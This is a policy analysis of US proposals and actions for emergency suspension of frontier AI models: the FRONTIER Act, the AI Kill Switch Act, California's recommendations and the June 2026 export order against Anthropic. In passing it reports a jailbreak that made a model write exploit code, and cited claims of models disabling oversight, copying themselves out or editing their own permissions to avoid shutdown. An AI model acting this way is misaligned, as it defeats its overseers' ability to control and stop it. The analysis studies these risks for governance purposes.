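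The exclusivity clause covers only federal officials, and the bill's separate limits on state law do not mention emergency shutdowns, so California could probably still create the shutdown power that Newsom's administration recommended.

### What supporters and companies have said

The sponsors have argued more for the bill as a whole than for section 8. In the release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praises a targeted approach that leaves startups alone, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wants Congress to act "before this technology outruns us". Suhas Subramanyam calls the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect". None of them explains why the Secretary of Commerce should be able to suspend a model, so the case for that power has to come mostly from its design and from outside supporters.

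King comes closest to making the case for a narrow, time-limited order. He argues that private specialists should do the technical work of judging safety, while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria and intervenes "only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk". On this view, companies can develop and release models without asking permission, and the emergency order is a backstop that lets the government act before a disaster.

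King also quotes praise from other groups. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy organization, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called that draft "net-negative as written", called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Both were judging the whole bill, which also cut back the draft's restrictions on state law, so their praise is weak evidence of how either man views section 8.

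OpenAI set out its position on June 2, before the order against Anthropic, OpenAI's own breach of Hugging Face and the bill's introduction. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments", and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

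This objection is to government approval before every release, so a company could hold it and still accept a rare emergency order. OpenAI also wrote that democratic institutions, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI development, which is hard to reconcile with a government that can never stop a release. But the company's insistence that developers remain responsible for deployment decisions suggests that it would at least want the emergency power reserved for exceptional cases.

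Anthropic's draft bill shows more clearly what a developer would accept. Its thresholds for casualties and damage are nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and it would also make its own procedure the only way to suspend a model. The main difference is that a judge would make the decision, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act alone.

### A definition borrowed from a transparency law

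The bill's definition of catastrophic risk follows the one in California's SB 53 almost word for word. SB 53 is a transparency law, and its definition determines which dangers a company must plan for and report on. If the definition is a little too narrow, a company's report under SB 53 will be less complete, but under section 8 of the bill the Secretary could be unable to stop a model that was about to kill people.

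The definition's list of conduct could exclude some deadly risks. For example, a model that helps engineers run a regional power grid might keep recommending settings that are likely to cause a deadly blackout. If the engineers are overseeing it, no weapon is involved, and the model is not evading anyone's control, the danger might easily pass the threshold of 50 casualties and still fall outside the definition. The single-incident rule has a similar effect. If a chatbot encouraged suicide in thousands of separate conversations, more than 50 people could die without any one incident reaching the threshold.

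The list would probably cover most cyberattacks that could do $1 billion in damage, so the common worry that it omits them is a weaker objection. An attack directed by humans would not count as conduct without human oversight, but the model's contribution might still count as help with a cyber weapon.

For an emergency power, Congress could drop the list and keep the thresholds for death and damage. A Secretary would then have to show only that the model was likely to contribute materially to a disaster of any kind. This would be less predictable for developers, who can at least test a model against a list. More narrowly, Congress could add failures of critical infrastructure to the list, which would cover the power grid.

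The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could also leave out dangerous models. The Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it, and King notes that better training methods may let a developer reach the same abilities with less computing. As the bill stands, the Secretary could not suspend a dangerous model trained below the threshold unless it was a modified or derived version of one already under an order. King would allow the threshold to be lowered as well as raised, or add a test of what a model can do.

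### A thinly provided office

Whoever decides to suspend a model will need experts who can tell whether it is dangerous or has only attracted alarming news coverage. The bill assigns the technical work to the Under Secretary for AI Security but creates that post in a single sentence of the definitions. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation. It funds the office only through registration fees, which can cover only the cost of the registry, and gives it no special authority to hire technical staff at competitive pay.

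The more generous June draft gave these duties to CAISI and authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029, according to King, who thinks Congress should still invest heavily in the center. Obernolte's separate bill would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding. The House Science Committee advanced that bill in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. If both bills passed, the Secretary could draw on CAISI's staff, although section 8 doesn't require it. Trahan's November outline would set up an Office of AI Security, which may be an attempt to fix the problem.

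The bill also gives the office little power to investigate. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment of a very large developer at any time, and could see the unredacted report and the material behind it. For a smaller frontier developer, the department would depend mainly on what the company chose to report. It could not demand internal records on its own authority, even while deciding whether to suspend the company's model.

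With so little expertise around the Secretary, a lot would depend on the Secretary's judgment and honesty. The incoming Democratic majority does not have confidence in the present Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, promising to investigate "corrupt abuse of power" by Lutnick and his department. The accusation came in a dispute over the chipmaker Nvidia, not over emergency orders, but it gives Democrats a reason to hesitate before letting that department control which AI models can run. They will have the votes to change the bill, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

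### Can anyone show that a risk is imminent?

More money and staff would help, but they would not remove the problem of proof. In October METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

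METR's conclusion would not support an order against the models Anthropic had in July. But suppose a later model were plainly capable of causing a catastrophe, and METR's other criticisms still applied. The main reason for reassurance would be gone, and nobody could say with confidence whether the model was safe. Would that count as a "foreseeable and material risk", or only as ignorance about whether a risk existed?

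A provisional order could probably rest on such evidence, since it needs only a preliminary determination. A final order would be harder to defend. A Secretary could argue that a very capable model with unproven safeguards is a present danger, as an untested dam above a town is. The company would answer that every frontier developer is in the same position, and that the Secretary had described the state of the science rather than an imminent risk from one model. That answer is somewhat persuasive because the law requires evidence about a particular developer. In practice, a Secretary would want more specific evidence, such as an escape from a test environment or signs that the model had deceived its developer.

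The review also suggests that public evidence is a poor basis for the decision. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who relied on published reports would have been too confident in that monitoring. The bill's verifiers would see the confidential material at the largest companies, so the long wait for verifiers is a more serious problem.

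The same uncertainty would make it hard to lift an order. If outside experts cannot confidently rule out misalignment in a model that is already in use, a developer may be unable to prove that a suspended one is safe. The 90-day limit helps because the Secretary has to justify each renewal. Specific criteria would help more, since a company can show that it has fixed a faulty sandbox even if it cannot show that its model has no dangerous aims.

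Section 8 will probably work better against weapons assistance than against loss of control. Evaluators can ask a model for help in making a pathogen more dangerous, have biologists judge the answers, and check whether a new filter blocks them. The Secretary could base both the finding and the criteria for lifting the order on such tests. There is no comparably direct test of whether a model will evade its developer's control, so the Secretary may have to act on much weaker evidence or wait for an incident.

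## The case for shutdown controls built in advance: the AI Kill Switch Act

An order to suspend a model has no effect until someone at the company turns the model off. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require developers to keep the means of doing so, and it assigns nobody to check afterward that they have done it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to build shutdown controls before any emergency, and would have the Department of Homeland Security verify that a company has carried out an order.

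Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, makes the basic argument in the July announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. He points out that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that controls are good for business, because developers who can stop their agents will "ship faster" and win customers. Even without a law, companies would build controls that win customers, so a mandate matters most for those that don't, such as the ability to stop a copy running on another company's servers.

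### Which companies and systems the bill covers

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company must meet two conditions besides the $500 million revenue threshold, which includes affiliates' revenue. It must operate a covered system, meaning one above the $100 million cost threshold, or a product that incorporates one. It must also offer the technology to outsiders through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.

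The AI Kill Switch Act's cost threshold probably covers smaller models than the FRONTIER Act does. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $3.40 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so an unchanged model might drop out of the AI Kill Switch Act's coverage.

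The revenue condition is harder to apply. If it applies to each model separately, a model released in January would have earned nothing the year before, and the bill would not cover it until the following year. It is also unclear how to count the revenue of a software company that builds another firm's model into a larger product. Homeland Security could settle such questions when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

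### What a company would have to build

Within the same 90 days, the department, acting through the director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to write a rule for covered companies. The rule would require each company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

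These abilities overlap, but a company needs all of them. Stopping inference would halt both internal and customer use, while suspending one account would cut off a single dangerous customer without affecting the others.

The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, which a company could match to how severe and immediate a risk was. The mildest is throttling the model, for example by giving it fewer chips. The company could also disable one capability, such as browsing the web, or move the work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The final rule might require none of these measures, because the department would only have to consider them.

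The timetable is odd because the department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, but only 90 days to require companies to be able to do it. Companies might have to build their controls before they saw the government's advice.

A more serious weakness is a clause that excuses technical defects. A violation caused by a defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible for faults found during routine maintenance. But the clause has no exception for emergencies, so a company whose off switch failed on the day of an order could apparently take a month to repair it without breaking the law. Congress should exclude failures to carry out an order from this clause.

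### The four kinds of covered incident

The government could issue an order only after one of these had happened:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system, or interference with one;
2. conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
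4. loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires harm. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission and a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. The government would only have to show that such behavior occurred, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to predict that the behavior could lead to disaster. This makes the Kill Switch Act better suited to models that evade control, for which predictions are least reliable.

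The definition may be too broad, however. If a coding agent edits the file that limits its permissions because the limits keep it from finishing a task, that is a loss of control under the bill, read literally, and the company would have to report it. Large developers might report many such events, most of them minor.

If a model could guide a terrorist through making a weapon such as a pathogen, there would be no covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act until someone used that help and at least ten people died, unless the model also did something else on the Act's list. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before the attack.

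All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or other structured testing. Without this exclusion, a company could trigger an order against itself by looking for dangerous behavior, which would give it a reason to test less thoroughly. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' own examples, which include the Hugging Face breach, an incident that began as a test. An August news report in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that models from Anthropic and Meta had since hacked other companies, also during cybersecurity testing.

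The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", so Homeland Security could argue that an exercise no longer counts as a test once an agent reaches a real company's servers. The developer would answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit. Congress could settle this by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

### The order and the inspection

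Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. For example, suspending one customer's account may be enough if an agent has altered its restrictions there, but the Secretary could justify stopping the model entirely if the same thing is happening in thousands of accounts.

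The company would then have to do three things as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system has been doing). It must tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as it can. It must also confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

Preserving the weights prevents a company from destroying evidence and lets investigators run the model in isolation to find out what went wrong. But someone then has to guard a copy of a model the government considers dangerous, and the bill sets no security standard for that copy.

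Once the company confirms compliance, the department must verify it through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Checking a public service is easy, because an inspector can send the model a request and see whether it responds. Internal use is much harder to check, because a data center looks much the same whichever model it is running. Inspectors would need records of which weights the company had loaded on which machines, and a way to tell whether those records were complete.

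The duty to verify begins only when the company confirms, so a company that said nothing would not trigger it. The department could still subpoena documents, open an investigation or ask the Attorney General to sue, and the company would risk penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying the order.

### What the bill leaves out

Under the bill, the department could require a company to have a way of throttling a model when there is evidence of a credible risk, but could not order the company to use it until an incident had occurred. The words "credible risk" appear only in the part on graduated controls. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, is wrong to say, in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

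A company would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with the 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act allows for reporting a loss of control. The model could therefore keep running for two weeks before the officials with the power to stop it learned of the incident.

An order would have no end date, and the Secretary would not have to say what the company must do to get it lifted. The company could ask for reconsideration or go to court, and might argue that the order was no longer proportionate because the danger had passed. But the Secretary would never have to review the order or justify continuing it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to do so every 90 days.

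The bill also contains no express power to stop training, and the actions it lists all concern finished systems. The list is not exhaustive, so a Secretary could try to argue that halting training is a proportionate response, but Lieu told CNBC in August, "We don't slow down how they build their models." A company could shut down a model and begin training its successor by the same methods the next day. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill does not extend an order to modified or derived models.

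The bill would not cover a developer that serves no outside customers, however powerful its models were. An order could probably apply to an unreleased model if its developer met the revenue condition through its other products, because the definition of a covered system depends only on computing costs.

Homeland Security might try to close the gap when it revises the definitions each year, because it must then consider the need to cover companies that could advance AI capabilities in national security. But a court might find that a department can adjust a condition Congress wrote but not remove it. It would be safer for Congress to cover developers based on the computing they use, whether or not they have customers.

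### What it takes to stop a model

A model that runs only on servers its developer controls is the easiest to stop. Customers' requests pass through a gateway, which checks their accounts and forwards each request to one of many identical copies of the model. Engineers could close the gateway in minutes, but this only ends customers' access. To stop inference, they must halt the copies, cancel long tasks still running and switch off the software that restarts failed copies. They also need a complete list of versions, because some customers may be using fine-tuned ones under different names.

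Developers also sell their models through cloud companies, which may run copies on their own machines and manage their own customer accounts. The developer may then be unable to shut those copies down itself. It would need a contract requiring the cloud company to stop them on request, and people on call at both companies at all hours. A technical control would be more reliable, such as a digital license that each copy must renew every few hours to keep working. If the cloud company earned enough from the model, the bill would also cover it, and the government could send orders to both companies.

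Other people use a model without knowing it, because a software company has built it into an accounting program or a customer service line. The developer can stop these uses by refusing the product's requests, but it may not know who the users are and would have to rely on the software company to warn them. Some products switch automatically to a second supplier when the first one fails. If that supplier is a cloud company offering the same model, the product would keep using the suspended model, so the developer has to cut off access through every supplier at about the same time.

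Internal agents may not go through the customer gateway. An engineer can start one on a research cluster, give it passwords to the company's systems and leave it working overnight. To stop them all, the company needs an up-to-date register of its agents and a way to cancel all their passwords at once. Even then, an ordinary program that an agent wrote and scheduled will keep running after the model stops, so someone has to find and check what the agents left behind.

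Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. Developers should therefore keep shutdown controls on systems that their AI agents cannot log in to. They should also practice a shutdown without the model's help, because engineers who rely on it to diagnose faults would lose it while dealing with a large one.

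No order can recall a model whose weights are already public. In the August interview, Lieu called open-weight models "a difficult problem" and said the bill as written would not affect them, though he might later include them in an alert system.

The text contains no such exemption, however. If a company sold access to a covered model and also published its weights, the bill, read literally, would require the company to be able to shut down copies running on strangers' computers. That is impossible, so the company could comply only by never publishing the weights. Homeland Security could avoid this result when it revises the definitions, because it must consider how developers make weights available. A simpler solution would be to limit the duty to copies the company controls, directly or through its contracts.

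### Hospitals, utilities and other dependent users

A government order that takes a model offline would also interrupt the work of businesses that depend on it, as TechRepublic warns, unless they have a second system ready to take over. Most businesses would face delay and expense, but the harm to a hospital would depend on how it uses the model. Doctors can write discharge notes themselves if the model that drafts them goes offline, though patients will wait longer to go home. But if the hospital uses the model to watch for early signs of sepsis and no longer has enough nurses to do that, a sudden shutdown could kill a patient the same night. Losing a model that helps balance the grid would likewise be more dangerous for a power company than losing one that writes its reports.

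Homeland Security must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rule on shutdown controls, but the bill does not repeat that instruction in the part on emergency orders. That part requires an order to be proportionate to the incident and does not mention the harm the shutdown itself would do. An alarming enough incident could therefore justify an immediate and total shutdown, however many hospitals used the model.

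The bill also has nothing like the compliance timeline in a FRONTIER Act order, which could give hospitals and utilities time to switch to an alternative. The company would notify them after receiving the order, and they might get the message just as the model stopped responding.

Congress could require the Secretary to weigh the harm to users who depend on the model and to allow a short transition when the danger permits one. The company could cut off the general public and keep a few hospitals connected. That would work if the danger came from malicious customers, but not if the model itself was evading control, because a hospital or a power grid would be one of the worst places to leave it running.

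Fallback systems also have problems. An earlier version of the same model is the easiest replacement because it accepts requests in nearly the same format, but it may have the same flaw. A rival's model probably avoids that flaw but may behave differently, so the hospital would need to test it in advance. And if thousands of organizations switched to the same rival at once, that company might not have enough chips to serve them.

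Preparation would help more than any wording in the order. Bureau of AI advises organizations to write down how they can disable each important AI system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else would break. It also advises them to rehearse the shutdown, first on paper and then live where feasible. The Kill Switch Act does not expressly require developers to run such drills, and it places no duty on a hospital that is only a customer. Regulators of hospitals and utilities are probably better placed to require backups, since they already know which services cannot stop.

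### The proposals of November 2026

California considered shutdown controls before Congress did. The California Legislature's 2024 bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have barred developers from training a covered model until they were able to carry out a prompt full shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that two years later, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, Newsom told state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch.

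The recommendations that followed on November 18 combine the emergency shutdown power with controls built in advance. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can do so. This requirement improves on the Kill Switch Act, which requires a company to maintain the ability to shut a model down but not to prove it before an incident.

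The recommendations would also cut the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days, the period in Lieu's bill, to 48 hours. A separate power would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap could apply to training and internal use, but it would restrict a kind of activity rather than a named model, so it is closer to a partial moratorium than to an emergency order.

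Lost Coast Outpost reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The state would therefore step in only after the company had the chance to act. A company that tried and failed would not have refused, so legislators should make clear that the power also covers failure. They can introduce bills from December 7.

That week's two federal proposals contain less detail about emergencies. The SAFE AI Act's test of serious and immediate danger suggests the government could act before an incident. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office does not name the official who would hold the power or mention a requirement to build shutdown controls in advance. The Act would set a minimum standard and let states go further, so California could presumably add such a requirement.

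According to Bureau of AI, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would widen incident reporting to include deception by models and incidents involving critical infrastructure. That would give the Commerce Department earlier warning of some behavior that counts as a covered incident in Lieu's bill. Bureau of AI lists no change to the emergency power.

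## The view that the executive can already stop a model: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Trump administration acted as though it already had the power to suspend a model, a power that the sponsors of these bills assume Congress must create. On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under the export control laws, and within hours the company had switched off its two newest models for every customer. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the government had applied export controls to hardware before but had never used them to withdraw a commercial AI product.

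### From a phone call to an order

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Only those safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities that had alarmed Washington in April.

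Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. The government, by Nolan's account, found out almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

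The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Accounts of the following hours conflict. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report in which the government side calls export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Both accounts could be true. Anthropic spent the calls arguing that the jailbreak was trivial and that other models could do the same things. Officials who thought the danger was grave probably took this as a refusal.

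### What Lutnick ordered

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as letting the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, tell a company confidentially that it now needs a license to export something. The bureau does not have to publish a rule first or invite comments. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

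According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, the order's main requirement was that Anthropic get a license, "until further notice", to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Foreign persons include everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered transfers to some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach.

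He cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, allows the bureau to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that this section applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and seems a better fit for a worldwide order.

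Lutnick's stated reason also concerned military intelligence. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This restates the legal test without giving facts to show that the models met it. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

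The order may have had another reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would justify an export control much better than a jailbreak that any American criminal could also use. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, and the later negotiations seem to have focused on the safeguards.

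### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic cut off Americans at home, which Lutnick had not ordered, because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not whether an engineer in Ohio is American or there on a work visa. Many people also use Anthropic's models through other companies' products, and Anthropic may not know who they are.

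Checking users' nationality might not have been enough to comply with the letter, which covered exports to any destination as well as releases to foreigners. If using the model over the internet counts as an export, Anthropic would also have needed a license to serve an American on vacation in Paris.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It put pressure on the government, because millions of Americans lost a product that the order allowed them to use. Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few American organizations connected if they could vouch for every employee, but it would have had to arrange this on a Friday evening, under threat of prosecution.

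The shutdown also interrupted safety work. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the model could also keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from working on the flaws that worried the government.

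But Anthropic's American staff could still use both models internally, and nothing in the reported terms stopped the company from training a successor. An export control therefore takes a model away from the American public only if the developer cannot tell foreigners from Americans. A company that verified every customer's identity could keep most of its domestic business running under such an order, and an all-American team could continue using the model internally with almost no change.

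### How the suspension ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met Commerce Department officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a partial return. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards but stayed offline, presumably because anyone could sign up for it.

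On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

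Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals from using the model. It may have changed nothing for that purpose, since Fable 5 came back to users worldwide. The government could coherently say that foreign access was dangerous only while the jailbreak worked, but that makes the order look more like a way to force a repair than a limit on exports.

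In the last paragraph of its June 30 letter, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, the department keeps the right to consider a new license requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic were to "fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic had first made those commitments as a way out of the emergency.

### The lawsuit came from a customer

News reports described only one lawsuit, and Anthropic did not join it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have affected the company even if Anthropic had been able to verify every user's nationality. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company cannot regain competitive ground lost during a suspension.

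MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which gave Legion most of what it wanted without a decision on whether the order had been lawful.

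Anthropic had good reasons to negotiate rather than sue. It had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and it was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Courts also have limited power to review export control decisions. A lawsuit might have taken longer than 18 days and angered the officials who could end the suspension with a letter. The company's compliance is therefore weak evidence that its lawyers thought the order was valid.

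### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Export controls developed around things that cross borders, such as machine tools, software and technical drawings. But Anthropic's models run on servers, and as Reddie explains, the weights of a hosted model can stay in the United States while people abroad use it. The government therefore had to treat something other than a shipment as the export.

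The first of three possibilities Rozenshtein considers is the weights. These are the easiest to control, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The law's "deemed export" rule also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule would cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic who can open the weights. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so this theory would not have required Anthropic to cut off those customers.

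The government could instead control the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and working code for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory would cover customers, who do receive the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate out the dangerous ones.

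The broadest theory treats any access to the running model as an export. The June order seems to depend on this theory, which has the weakest legal support. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rules on ordinary software also weaken the government's case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which a programmer can read, may be a deemed export, but giving them the finished program is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

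The department's best response is that a rival with access to a model can train its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a rival can copy much of what a model can do by asking it enough questions, access starts to resemble a slow release of the technology. But the same argument would apply to a finished program that could be reverse-engineered, and the regulations do not treat that possibility as enough to count as a release.

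The House has also acted as if the law had a gap. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote suggests that many members were unsure the power already existed, but it does not prove that the power was missing in June, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick on June 18 that the order appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities".

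Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay calls the backing for the order novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, and the published text makes the government's position look worse, because Lutnick used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict everyone. The order was probably lawful in keeping Anthropic's foreign staff from the weights, but the part that took the models away from customers would have been much harder to defend.

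The administration had given up one firmer basis for the order. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department wrote a rule that would have put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. In May 2025, the department under President Trump announced that it was rescinding the rule. Even that rule would have covered only weights, so a control on customers would still have needed the theory about access.

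### Emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act

The idea that a president could use existing laws against an AI model predates the June order. In their 2024 memo for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues considered export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act. As they had anticipated, existing law proved only partly adequate in 2026. The administration stopped a model without a new statute, but had to rely on an improvised legal theory and a series of private letters.

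The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. The act therefore fits hosted models better in one respect, because a president would not have to argue that answering a question is the same as handing over technology.

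But the Act has an exception for "informational materials", meant to protect the free exchange of ideas across borders. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. A court might agree about essays and translations but not about a working cyberweapon. The Harvard Law Review essay finds that an existing emergency declaration about information technology fits badly, because it was meant for foreign products entering the United States. A president could declare a new emergency, but the order would still have to concern foreign interests. These powers would therefore be poorly suited to a domestic danger, such as a model escaping its developer's control in Virginia.

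The Defense Production Act has no such foreign requirement. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry toward military needs. The government can use it to make companies accept defense contracts ahead of other work, to allocate materials and facilities, and to collect information about industries that matter for defense. Biden used the last of these powers in 2023 to order developers to report on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

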